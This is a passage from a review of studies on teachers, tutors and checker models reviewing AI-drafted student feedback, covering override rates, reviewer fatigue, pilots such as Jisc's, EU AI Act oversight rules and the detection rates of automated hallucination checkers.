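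Overall accuracy doesn't rule out bias toward one of the two groups, though. The pipeline disagreed with the expert on about five items per essay, while FeedbackWriter's benefit was only about two items. If the pipeline scored students who had followed its hints slightly too high, that could account for much of the gain.

Comparing the expert's scores for the two groups would be a better test, but 60 essays are too few to detect a five-point difference reliably. At the expert's pace, scoring 300 revised essays would take about 65 hours, which is a lot of work but possible. People did grade the quiz, without knowing which kind of feedback each student had received, and it showed no difference between the groups.

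### How many wrong verdicts stood

Assistants overrode 11.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts on rubric items and kept the rest. The researchers take this as evidence that assistants did not accept suggestions blindly. The overrides do show that assistants were checking, but whether they overrode enough depends on how many verdicts were wrong.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the assistants missed, though the researchers do not report one. In the expert's sample, GPT-4o was wrong on 15.4% of verdicts. If it was wrong equally often on the verdicts that assistants reviewed, and if every override was right, then assistants corrected 11.3% of all verdicts and left 4.1% wrong. They therefore missed about a quarter of the wrong verdicts.

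This is the best case for repair, since a verdict can only be "satisfied" or "missing". Overriding a verdict therefore either corrects an error completely or creates one.

| Share of overrides that were right | Share of wrong verdicts corrected | Wrong verdicts per 100 after review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 4.1 |
| 90% | 66% | 6.4 |
| 80% | 59% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 37% | 15.4 |

Review therefore reduced the error rate if more than half of the overrides were right, which seems very likely given how well the assistants knew the course. But under these assumptions, the assistants caught at most about three-quarters of the wrong verdicts.

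The estimate treats one expert's verdicts as correct. Assistants on this course disagreed about how much explanation an item required, so another expert might have counted fewer of GPT-4o's verdicts as wrong. The sample is also fairly small. If the 2,100 judgements were independent, the share of wrong verdicts that stood in the best case would be between a fifth and a third. But an expert who interprets a rubric item unusually will do so in every essay on that assignment, so the uncertainty is larger than this range suggests.

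Another assumption is that assistants flipped every verdict they disagreed with. They had a reason to, since they used the verdicts to work out scores, but some may have written their own comment without changing the checkbox.

The published override counts also conflict. The researchers report 2,747 overrides, but their average of 2.83 per essay across 703 essays gives about 1,990. If the lower number is right, assistants overrode 8% of verdicts and left nearly half of the wrong ones unchanged.

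Overrides fell from about 4.6 per essay on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second. Different assistants used the software each time, so the fall wasn't simply due to growing complacency. The researchers attribute it to a clearer rubric for the second assignment, and they may be right. But half of the expert's 60 essays came from each assignment, so if GPT-4o was rarely wrong on the second, it must have been wrong very often on the first. For example, an error rate of 5% on the second would imply about 26% on the first, where assistants overrode only about 13%.

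### What the assistants noticed

In interviews, all the assistants said they kept in mind that the AI could be wrong and formed their own judgement before checking its verdict. The logs don't record when an assistant reached a judgement, so they can't be used to confirm this. Several assistants found GPT-4o too strict and preferred it that way. One explained, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something."

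The expert's judgements suggest that this happened. Besides the accuracy of 84.6%, the researchers report a recall of 85.6%. If this is the share of satisfied items that GPT-4o recognised, it must have wrongly accepted about one in six of the items that students had missed. It would have been too lenient about as often as it was too strict. Assistants may have thought it strict because they noticed its overly strict judgements more easily.

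A wrong verdict from GPT-4o did not always lead to a wrong comment, because assistants left about three-quarters of the rubric items without one (they wrote 6,121 comments on 24,853 items). If GPT-4o wrongly marked an item as missing and the assistant left the box empty, the student never saw the mistake. But a student was probably not told about a real gap in the essay if the assistant agreed with GPT-4o that a missing item was satisfied.

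The 97.6% accuracy of the delivered comments is weak evidence about omissions, because GPT-4.1 checked only whether those comments misrepresented the economics. A comment that got the economics right would pass even if it asked for something the student had already included.

About 85 of 3,548 points in the reviewed comments were inaccurate, compared with about 112 of 2,794 when assistants wrote alone. Within those limits, the suggestions don't seem to have introduced more false statements than assistants make by themselves. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is too small to show that the suggestions made comments more accurate, since GPT-4.1's labels differed from the researchers' own 1.3% of the time.

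Assistants edited 806 of the roughly 4,500 suggestions they inserted, or 18%. Many of these edits made a correct comment more useful. One student had called two products "substitutes" when the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The student might have thought the essay already answered GPT-4o's question about how the products were related, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, some assistants replaced several comments on separate items with one about the concept.

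As in the earlier think-aloud sessions, assistants said that GPT-4o had caught student mistakes they would have overlooked. Several who had worked without it realised they had missed something in the first version only when they graded the revised essay, which the student had written without that advice.

### Supervised chat in British schools

In the trial of LearnLM on the Eedi mathematics platform, tutors reviewed drafts under more time pressure, because a student was waiting for each message. They sent about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* also reports what the students learned.

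The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 received a pre-written hint about the mistake, and the other 74 entered a chat. The platform randomly decided whether the tutor in each chat would write alone or supervise LearnLM. When students agreed to take part, they knew that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same whether or not the tutor was using it.

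| Students who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question in the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat clearly worked better than a hint for correcting the immediate mistake. The last row matters most for deciding whether tutors should write the messages themselves or supervise LearnLM, because it concerns a new topic. The researchers emphasise that supervised LearnLM led by 5.5 percentage points there, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could also have been slightly worse. They estimate a 93.6% probability that it was better.

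That probability may be too high. The 74 students had 971 chats in total. The analysis adjusts for each student's earlier performance but otherwise seems to treat the chats as independent. The comparison also includes only students who started the next unit on the same day, as they did after 70% of the supervised chats and 75% of the others. If supervised chats took longer, slower students may have run out of lesson time more often, leaving a stronger group to answer the next question.

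After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors worked normally and six others played students. Chats lasted 5.1 minutes on average when tutors supervised LearnLM and 3.9 minutes without it. But tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM instead of 2.3, so they would complete about 41 per hour instead of 35. The researchers estimate that this would cut the cost of a chat by 13.6%.

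Supervising several chats at once saves tutors time but could make their review worse. The simulation added chats until the tutor called for help or a student had waited more than a minute, and nobody measured whether tutors caught fewer errors as the number of chats rose. Most of LearnLM's known factual errors misrepresented the conversation, so a tutor handling three or four chats has to remember what each student said to catch them.

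LearnLM also affected how the tutors taught. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from its drafts, and one compared the experience to watching another teacher. Tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing alone on the same day, so they could have used LearnLM's questions in the chats they wrote alone. This would make the two conditions more alike and hide some of LearnLM's benefit.

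### The missing comparison

Both trials compared reviewed AI feedback with feedback that people wrote alone. Neither included a group that received unreviewed AI feedback, so the trials can't show how much the reviewers contributed. The economics students might have revised just as well if they had received GPT-4o's comments unreviewed.

The FeedbackWriter paper acknowledges this gap and gives reasons to expect that review helps. Assistants overrode thousands of verdicts, often preferred the stock comments and edited hundreds of suggestions. This shows that the comments would have been different without review, but not that students would have done worse. Whether review helps students matters for the course's budget, because assistants took as long to review the suggestions as to write comments without them.

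Research on AI tutors without human review is inconclusive. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI tuition in mathematics was largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one tuition from a person. The results may differ because of the subjects, the models or the human tutors. Tutoring also differs from commenting on finished essays.

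In a less encouraging trial, Ahmed and colleagues had teaching assistants check and adjust AI-drafted feedback in an introductory programming course. *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that students did not perform better as a result, and that some assistants relied on the drafts so much that they failed to correct inaccuracies. Human review therefore does not guarantee better revisions.

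Eedi's second trial will not isolate the effect of tutor supervision. Eedi's *Launched* describes a study with 1,525 students in ten British schools, with results due in summer 2026. According to the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student stays in one group throughout and takes a standardised test before and after, which should measure lasting learning much better. But tutors supervise the AI in both groups that use it, and those groups differ in how much information the AI has about the student.

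Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support causal conclusions, up from 20 in its previous review eight months earlier. The number has grown fastest for tools that students use directly and more slowly for tools that help teachers.

### Letting students ask for a reviewer

Phung and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, in which students received AI hints immediately and an instructor became involved only if a student asked. They tested it with 82 students in a four-week online course on Python for data science, part of a master's degree at the University of Michigan.

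Students could ask GPT-4o for a hint about planning a solution, finding a bug or improving working code. The hint arrived in about 20 seconds, and students could rate it as helpful or unhelpful. Students who rated a hint unhelpful could pass the problem to an instructor, who saw the code, the hint and any notes the student had written, but not the student's name.

Students requested 673 hints and rated 146 of them (22%) as unhelpful. Nine students passed a total of 16 of those on to the instructor. Replies took 13.5 hours on average, mostly because the instructor was offline, and the wait may have discouraged students from passing on more. Students kept working on the problem while they waited, but they had solved it by the time of the reply in only a quarter of cases.

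Phung and colleagues expected this arrangement to prevent over-reliance, because the instructor already knew that the student had found the hint unhelpful and so didn't have to detect the problem. But one of the researchers assessed the 16 replies and judged only seven to be good. The other nine were incorrect, too uninformative, unclear or aimed at the wrong problem.

The instructor's replies were worst when the AI's hint had been incorrect. One of seven was good, compared with six of nine when the hint had failed for another reason. Most likely, some bugs were hard for both GPT-4o and the instructor. The incorrect hint could also have misled the instructor, who saw it before replying, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

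These numbers are very small, and only one instructor wrote the replies and one researcher judged them. The instructor's success rate was probably higher on ordinary problems, because students asked for help only with bugs they hadn't managed to fix. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert who knows a draft is faulty will repair it.

The researchers print one instructor's reply as an example of better-targeted help, but it contains a mistake. The student wanted to rank airlines by number of flights and then by delays. The instructor explained how to sort by several columns with the "groupby" command, but described options that belong to "sort_values". The link included in the reply may have cleared this up.

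Relying on students to ask for review saves staff time. The instructor took 17.8 minutes on average to reply after opening a request, so all 16 replies took less than five hours. Checking all 673 hints in advance would take about 15 hours at the 80 seconds per message that instructors needed with REVA, and students would no longer get hints immediately.

This approach saves effort but leaves most hints unchecked. A student who believes a wrong hint has no reason to report it, and learners in the chatbot experiment described earlier seldom reported errors. Phung and colleagues did not check the hints that students found helpful, so some of those may have been wrong too.

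The instructor could not continue the conversation through the tool and never learned whether the replies had helped. Students could not use the tool to send back a poor reply from the instructor, so the instructor's mistakes were even less likely to be discovered than GPT-4o's.

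## Field studies and pilots: reviewing over months, and what rules require

The instructor in Phung and colleagues' course wrote only 16 replies in four weeks. Many reviewers do this work every week, alongside teaching and marking, and they may not stay careful for a whole term. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course, where an AI learning assistant helped 159 students with weekly exercises.

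### Three months of reading chat logs

The tutors commented on chats that had already taken place, so they couldn't stop a wrong explanation from reaching a student. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work, using notes from twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. They didn't count the assistant's errors or check how many the tutors noticed.

By the second workshop, all eight tutors found the work repetitive. Over the term they called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", and one did not want "to read it anymore". The workload was manageable, at a minimum of five conversations a week. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to oversee an AI. The tutors also mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings.

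A bored tutor probably reads less closely, but the study can't confirm that. The questionnaires also suggest less boredom than the workshops do, since tutors rated the reviewing about as stimulating as their tutoring job as a whole.

In the first workshop, the tutors' biggest concern was that they couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. For the first two months the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before they changed the assistant. This problem may be smaller when a teacher edits a draft before delivery, because the teacher at least sees the new version. Repetition is probably just as bad in that setting, and instructors in the REVA research complained of it too.

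In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by features such as length | Valued the control, though the work still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat, with a comment, for the other tutors | Valued the "sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own comments | Found it useful but wanted it more often |
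| New assistant behaviour | Used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions, once | Wanted continuous changes that they could see |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Said little about it, though one used it to discuss hard cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student in a chat | Said little about it, though some used it to address specific errors |

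The filter and peer sharing helped most, judging by what the tutors said. After the changes, seven of the eight rated themselves more competent at the task, and the other reported no change. Yet all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so, despite their praise for peer sharing. The researchers suggest that some contact with colleagues made tutors notice how little of it the task offered. The tutors got all six changes at once and had only about three weeks to use them, and no group kept the old interface, so the ratings can't show which change had which effect.

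The filter could also make the review worse at finding errors. Eight tutors reading five conversations a week for twelve weeks would cover 480 conversations. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors would read about a fifth of them if each interaction was one conversation. Tutors liked using the filter to find the most stimulating chats, but the assistant may wrongly tell a student that an answer is correct in a short, dull one. A course could keep the filter and also give each tutor a few randomly chosen chats, which would provide a fairer sample of the assistant's mistakes.

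Student messaging was the only change that let a tutor correct an error for the student who had read it. But students couldn't reply, and one tutor used the feature to write comments meant for the assistant.

Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same kind of behaviour in opposite ways in two chats. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't solve this, because nobody can measure how well a reviewer detects errors until someone has decided what counts as an error. The teaching team has to choose that standard, though an interface can display it and show tutors where they disagree.

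Some tutors enjoyed learning from how the assistant answered students, as did some of the tutors who supervised LearnLM. Faas and colleagues see a risk in designing the work around this benefit. A tutor who learns to explain statistics from the assistant may become less able to judge its explanations independently.

### Approval as a matter of routine

Faas and colleagues also make a stronger claim about review before delivery, which is that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". The argument builds on Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, who compare a person in the loop to a gate that every output must pass, and a person on the loop to a switch that can change what the process does. (Kevin Baum is an author of both papers.)

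On Tutoria, no comment goes out until a teacher approves it. But the software could enforce that rule even if the teacher clicked "approve" without reading. If oversight means being prepared and able to correct the system, requiring a click does not make the teacher either prepared or able to do so.

The same person can have both roles, so a teacher who reads each draft critically before approving it is both a gate and an overseer. The value of this review depends on what the teacher would do with a bad draft. Baum and Laux make the related point that watching a system and deciding not to intervene does not change a sound output, but still has value if the person watching would have stopped a defective one.

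This suggests that routine approval has some value. Few teachers would approve every draft no matter what it said, and even a quick look can stop a gross error. On Eedi, a tutor removed Chinese characters from the middle of an English sentence, and on Tutoria, a teacher replaced a draft that was in the wrong language. The invented "trusting" reviewer caught only 21 of the 70 flawed drafts in every 1,000, fully repaired about 15 of those and spoiled about one sound draft. That still reduced the number of flawed messages from 70 to 56.

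The reply is correct but doesn't help students much. Students can see stray Chinese characters for themselves, but they are much less likely to notice praise for a wrong answer or a fluent explanation that gets a concept wrong. A quick review therefore tends to remove the least harmful errors. It may even make the remaining ones more harmful, if students trust a comment more because they believe their teacher has checked it.

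A course could find out which kind of approval it has by occasionally giving reviewers a deliberately flawed draft, and withholding it from students if a reviewer approves it.

### Jisc's pilot and the problem of time

Reviewers can fall into routine approval for reasons other than laziness. Jisc, a body that supports UK colleges and universities with digital technology, began a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback in 2025. The pilot let institutions choose how to use the tools but required a person to oversee any marking or feedback they produced. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop*, published in May 2026, describes how that rule worked in practice.

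One problem was "unintentional steering", in which a teacher who reads the AI's full evaluation finds it hard to form a different view. Another was minimal checking, in which the teacher glances at the student's work and the AI's comments and clicks "next". Jisc first took this for a lack of diligence but later saw some logic in it, because the institutions had joined the pilot to reduce workload, and a teacher who studies both closely may wonder what the AI is for.

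*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, makes a general argument for this worry. Older AI tools produced a single score, and a person could consider whether it made sense in context. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so checking its work properly takes the same time and expertise that the tool was supposed to save. The paper concludes that expecting both the full savings and meaningful oversight is "incoherent".

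This is too strong for feedback, because writing a comment takes time as well as deciding what it should say. One of the assistants interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* said that "the main time is writing those comments". A reviewer who reads the essay as carefully as before could still save some writing time. The saving may be small, however, since assistants who used FeedbackWriter took as long as those without it, although they sent more detailed comments. A university that adopts such a tool to improve feedback may succeed, but if it has already cut staff hours, it is in effect asking reviewers to do minimal checking.

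Jisc recommends what it calls dual marking. The teacher makes notes on the student's work before seeing the AI's feedback. The teacher then gives the AI those notes, along with comments on its draft, and the AI writes a second draft. To save time, the teacher focuses on the overall quality of the work and a few features that stand out, and leaves the detailed criteria to the AI.

This should reduce steering, because the teacher already has an opinion when the draft appears. It probably does less for errors of detail. A teacher who wrote only "nearly there, good structure" about the averaging function can't use that note to check the claim that the loop misses the last number. The second draft may also contain new errors, so somebody has to read it too. Jisc calls the approach successful on the basis of discussions with staff and feedback forms, but gives no figures for errors or time. Judging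 first didn't improve overall accuracy in the experiment with radiologists, which is a reason to test the approach.

Graide, one of the tools in the pilot, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't use a language model. It looks for similarities between pieces of student work and suggests comments that the same teacher has already written. The teacher is unlikely to see an invented fact, so the main task is to check that an old comment fits the new work. As with REVA's copied edits, a mistake in the original comment could spread to many students.

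### What teachers say they check

Schoolteachers describe similar pressures. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, report on 19 teachers in Washington State who used the Colleague AI platform for assessments in their own classes. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, cover the same seven-week pilot more fully, so the two reports count as one source. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

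The teachers were wary of the AI's marks. One set an assessment out of 10 points and found that the platform had marked some students out of 20. Another said it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. The teachers were happier with the written comments, which many treated as a first draft. As one put it, "I still review and make final grading decisions."

Thirteen teachers answered a survey about the quality of the feedback. With each teacher weighted equally, 57% considered it clear and useful, 24% vague or unhelpful, and 18% incorrect or misleading. The 18% is two or three teachers. Because it is a share of teachers rather than comments, it can't be compared with the 7% error rate in the Munich mock exam. Teachers who noticed no errors may have received accurate feedback or overlooked mistakes.

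Teachers distrusted the marks more than the comments, perhaps partly because a mark out of 20 on a ten-point assessment is easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a comment. They also paid attention to whether comments sounded like them, and one had the AI rewrite its feedback as "one paragraph in teacher voice". Students might welcome such a comment more, but changing the voice doesn't correct any errors, and it may make a false statement more convincing.

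In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), 25 schoolteachers at a summer workshop gave similar reasons for wanting oversight. After trying AI-written rubrics and feedback on a sample programming exercise, they complained of generic language, wording that didn't suit the students' age, and priorities that differed from their own. They found the AI's feedback harsher than their own but more detailed. Most of their complaints were about fit, which a teacher can judge without searching for factual errors.

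Time pressure affected what teachers were willing to do. A mathematics teacher in Washington said the platform saved time only if its comments matched what the teacher would have said, because "otherwise I have to re-do it anyway". The pilot probably understates this pressure, because Liu and colleagues paid the teachers and asked them to spend five to ten hours a week on it, and four of the 25 who signed up withdrew at the start for lack of time.

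*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that education departments count checking in teachers' workload, including time spent comparing AI output with the textbook and revising feedback. It also suggests different checks for different material. A teacher working alone can compare exam questions with a prescribed textbook, while a subject head might review a term's learning objectives. Teachers have no such textbook to check essay feedback against, which makes it harder to decide how much checking time to allow.

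### How students respond

Students in the Washington pilot also did some checking. An English teacher told Tian and colleagues that students were confused by warm comments next to low scores and came to ask whether the grade was right. Students can notice this kind of contradiction without knowing the subject, but they would have had less reason to ask about a mistaken comment that matched the score.

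The students also wanted their teacher to read their work. When a science teacher asked students whether the AI could grade everything, "they all said no". They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, and feared that the AI would work like a checklist. The same teacher thought the AI's feedback was better than the teacher's own. For these students, review had a purpose besides catching errors, and a teacher who approved comments without reading the work would not fulfill that purpose, even if every comment was correct.

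Other students liked getting quick feedback before anyone else saw their work, and one teacher said it gave struggling students confidence. Some found the comments too long. Teachers reported all of this, since the researchers had no direct contact with students.

### Stated caution and actual behaviour

Teachers' behaviour in other studies gives reason to doubt those who say they review carefully, though they may be right. On Tutoria, teachers sent most drafts unchanged, and Borchers and colleagues found that many never edited one. In Greece, teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an algorithm, even though they rated the algorithm less able than a colleague.

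These were different teachers using different systems, and an unchanged draft may have needed no changes. Tian and colleagues can't settle the question for their own teachers. Their records show that the AI had graded a median of 92% of the submitted work, but they don't report how many comments the teachers edited. Their claim that teachers didn't treat the AI's output as final rests on interviews and surveys of volunteers.

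Teachers' complaints about length do match their edits. Borchers and colleagues cite research in which trainee English teachers found AI feedback too long and dense, and the teachers on Tutoria shortened long drafts. Reviewers can see at a glance that a comment is too long and know how to fix it, but they may want to catch false statements and still fail to find them.

FeedbackWriter comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence about the same people. All the assistants interviewed said they formed their own judgement, and the logs show that they did overrule the AI. Even on the most favourable assumptions, though, they left about a quarter of its wrong verdicts in place, so reviewers can evidently be sincerely cautious and still miss quite a few errors.

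### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

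They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises this requirement as hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the school decides how many drafts a teacher has to review. Awareness may also not be enough. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that the computer could be wrong and still followed many of its wrong instructions.

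The high-risk uses in education are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. A comment on homework could arguably count as evaluating learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) resolve this by separating summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve.

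Under the draft, a system is high-risk if it proposes marks for work that counts towards a final grade, but not if it only gives feedback during a course. Article 14 therefore doesn't apply to a tool whose only purpose is to give feedback, such as telling students to test their averaging function on an empty list, unless the tool also proposes a mark that counts.

A system can also become high-risk because of how its feedback is used. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports, with grades and advice, help the teacher decide final grades. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the draft mentions steering a student's later lessons as one purpose of evaluating learning outcomes, but also says that systems that adapt lessons to a student's performance should not be high-risk.

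A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so a company can't take a grading tool out of the high-risk category just by requiring a teacher to approve each grade. Some tools with a minor role are exempt, such as one that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), they are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

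The high-risk rules for education don't apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date as 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter for state schools.

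The same amendment weakened a duty that isn't limited to high-risk systems. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. A school that uses AI only for ungraded comments still has this duty, but can meet it without checking whether its teachers catch errors.

### No required detection rate

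In England, Ofqual doesn't allow AI to decide marks alone. According to Jisc's summary of Ofqual's position, fairness, validity and public confidence depend on active human oversight. The summary gives no figure for how many errors that oversight should catch.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it too sets no minimum detection rate, and it doesn't require schools to test reviewers with flawed drafts. It requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and even there it allows exceptions.

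Technical standards could eventually make "effectively" measurable by describing how to test human oversight. These standards are late, which the European Parliament and Council gave as one reason for amending the Act. Testing would probably remain voluntary for systems that give ungraded feedback, because they fall outside Article 14 under the draft guidelines.

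## Tests of automated checkers and of training for reviewers

Course staff who want reviewers to catch more errors could have a second model check each draft of feedback first, or teach reviewers where the model that wrote it tends to make mistakes. Researchers have tested both methods, though mostly on tasks other than reviewing feedback.

### A second model as checker

*Dean of LLM Tutors* describes an automated checker for educational feedback. It reads the assignment, the student's work and the draft feedback, then labels the draft on 16 dimensions. Six concern content, such as whether the comments are specific. Seven record which kinds of feedback the draft contains, such as advice on next steps. The last three cover hallucinations, meaning conflicts with the input, within the draft or with known facts. One draft praised a student for adding 12 animals to a database when the student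 had added 20, and later gave the total as 20. The human labeller recorded conflicts both with the input and within the draft.

Eight models from OpenAI and Google wrote feedback on 200 computer science submissions. The submissions were imitations of real ones, written by a language model to protect privacy. Three researchers labelled 16 drafts together and divided up the rest. They used 100 drafts to fine-tune GPT-4.1 (train it further) and apparently kept the other 100 for testing.

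Without fine-tuning, four OpenAI models matched 73% to 75% of the human labels, and adding examples to the rubric made little difference. The best fine-tuned GPT-4.1 matched 79.8%, compared with an average of 78.3% for the human labellers. The first version of the study called this human expert level, but the model's F1 score was 79.4%, below the labellers' 82.6%.

F1 combines precision, the share of a checker's flags that are right, with recall, the share of faults it flags (the detection rate, H):

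F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker that never flags anything has an F1 of zero for faults, even if its accuracy is high. For labels with several possible values, researchers can calculate F1 for each value and average the results. Two other fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 matched 67.5% of labels on the content dimensions, slightly more than the humans' 65.9%, but their F1 was 26.9%, against the humans' 71.4%. A checker would get exactly the models' figures by giving every draft the most common score on each content dimension.

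### How many hallucinations the checkers caught

The latest version of the study adds Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Readers can combine it with accuracy and F1 to work out roughly what each checker flagged. Each of the 100 test drafts had three hallucination labels, and the published figures are consistent with 62 of the 300 labels recording a hallucination.

| Checker | Hallucinations flagged (of 62) | False alarms (of 238) | Accuracy |
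|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 79.3% |
| GPT-4.1, rubric only | 5 | 1 | 80.7% |
| o3-pro, rubric with examples | 20 | 0 | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on labels | 25 | 19 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on explained labels | 46 | 94 | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on both | 57 | 143 | 50.7% |

On this reconstruction, the checker with the best overall score missed 37 of the 62 hallucinations. Its accuracy on them was only two points higher than if it had flagged nothing.

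The researchers could not explain why accuracy collapsed when they added explained labels to the training. For hallucinations, much of the drop seems to come from a much lower threshold for flagging. The versions of GPT-4.1 trained on plain labels and on both kinds are almost equally able to tell hallucinations from other cases (d' is about 1.15), but the criterion for flagging, c, falls from about 0.8 to −0.8 when explained labels are added.

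The finding that o3-pro raised no false alarms warrants some caution, because the human labellers consulted hallucination labels from o3 and o3-pro while choosing their own. If they tended to agree with o3-pro, some of its false alarms would have been counted as correct.

The human scores also come from the 16 practice drafts, not the 100 test drafts. In the latest version of the paper, the reported human accuracy on hallucinations drops from 96.3% to 89.7%, but the overall human average is still given as 78.3%. Recalculating that average from its parts gives about 77.1%. People are still much more accurate than every checker on hallucinations, and the paper now describes automated review as a safeguard, not a guarantee.

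The researchers then used the fine-tuned checker to compare feedback from ten models. In the first version, it found no hallucinations in 200 messages from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the score in the latest version implies that it found one. But the checker misses more than half of hallucinations, so these results can't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly ever produces them.

### Blocking, flagging or rewriting

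A course could let the checker block suspect feedback drafts, flag them for a person, or send them back for a rewrite. *Dean of LLM Tutors* proposes versions of all three but tests none of them.

Blocking makes false alarms harmful because nobody sees the sound drafts it removes. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts are flawed. If the checker fine-tuned on labels had the same error rates on whole drafts as on individual labels, it would block about 28 flawed drafts and 74 sound ones. Many of the students left without feedback would probably be those who needed it most, since GPT-4 made more errors about wrong answers in the Munich mock exam. False alarms were also common in a medical test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that 284 of 606 flagged instances were true hallucinations and 235 were the verifier's mistakes.

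Flagging is safer, since a person can dismiss a false alarm. The flag should identify what might be wrong. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people answered questions with the help of AI output. When the output was heavily hallucinated, they were right 81% of the time with specific warnings, 69% with a standard warning and 56% with none.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI answers and the source documents. Highlighting suspect sentences raised their accuracy from 78% to 84%. Accuracy was 87.5% when contradicted and unsupported sentences had separate colours. Adding explanations did not raise it further, although people tended to rank this version as the most useful.

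These highlights came from GPT-5, which flagged all 104 sentences with planted faults and only 19 of 501 sound ones. GPT-5 had also generated the text, which probably made checking easier. People's accuracy was lower when Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in a later, exploratory test.

A rewrite can work well if the checker has found the right problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fixed about 91% of planted errors when a comment pointed them out and 82% without one. A real checker's comments will sometimes be wrong, and a rewrite could then add an error to a sound draft. Running the checker again doesn't solve this, because it may repeat its mistake. In the averaging function example, a checker that detects only the false sentence about the loop will approve a rewrite that still omits the empty list.

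### When both models make the same mistake

A checker is useful only if it is right where the first model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the models share errors only by coincidence.

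The same formula can describe a model that writes feedback and another that checks it. Suppose the first model misjudges 70 of 1,000 student answers. The checker judges each answer on its own, also gets 70 wrong, and flags any draft it disagrees with. If the errors are uncorrelated, both models misjudge about 5 of the same answers. If ρ is 0.36, one of the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, both misjudge about 28. If they make the same mistake on each of those answers, the checker fails to flag about 28 of the 70 flawed drafts.

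Using a checker from another company is one possible way to reduce shared errors. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed the rate of shared errors, partly because that rate depended heavily on the models' own error rates. In the invented course, the same reduction in ρ would cut the number of unflagged flawed drafts from 28 to 22. The benefit is larger here because correlation accounts for most shared errors when errors are rare.

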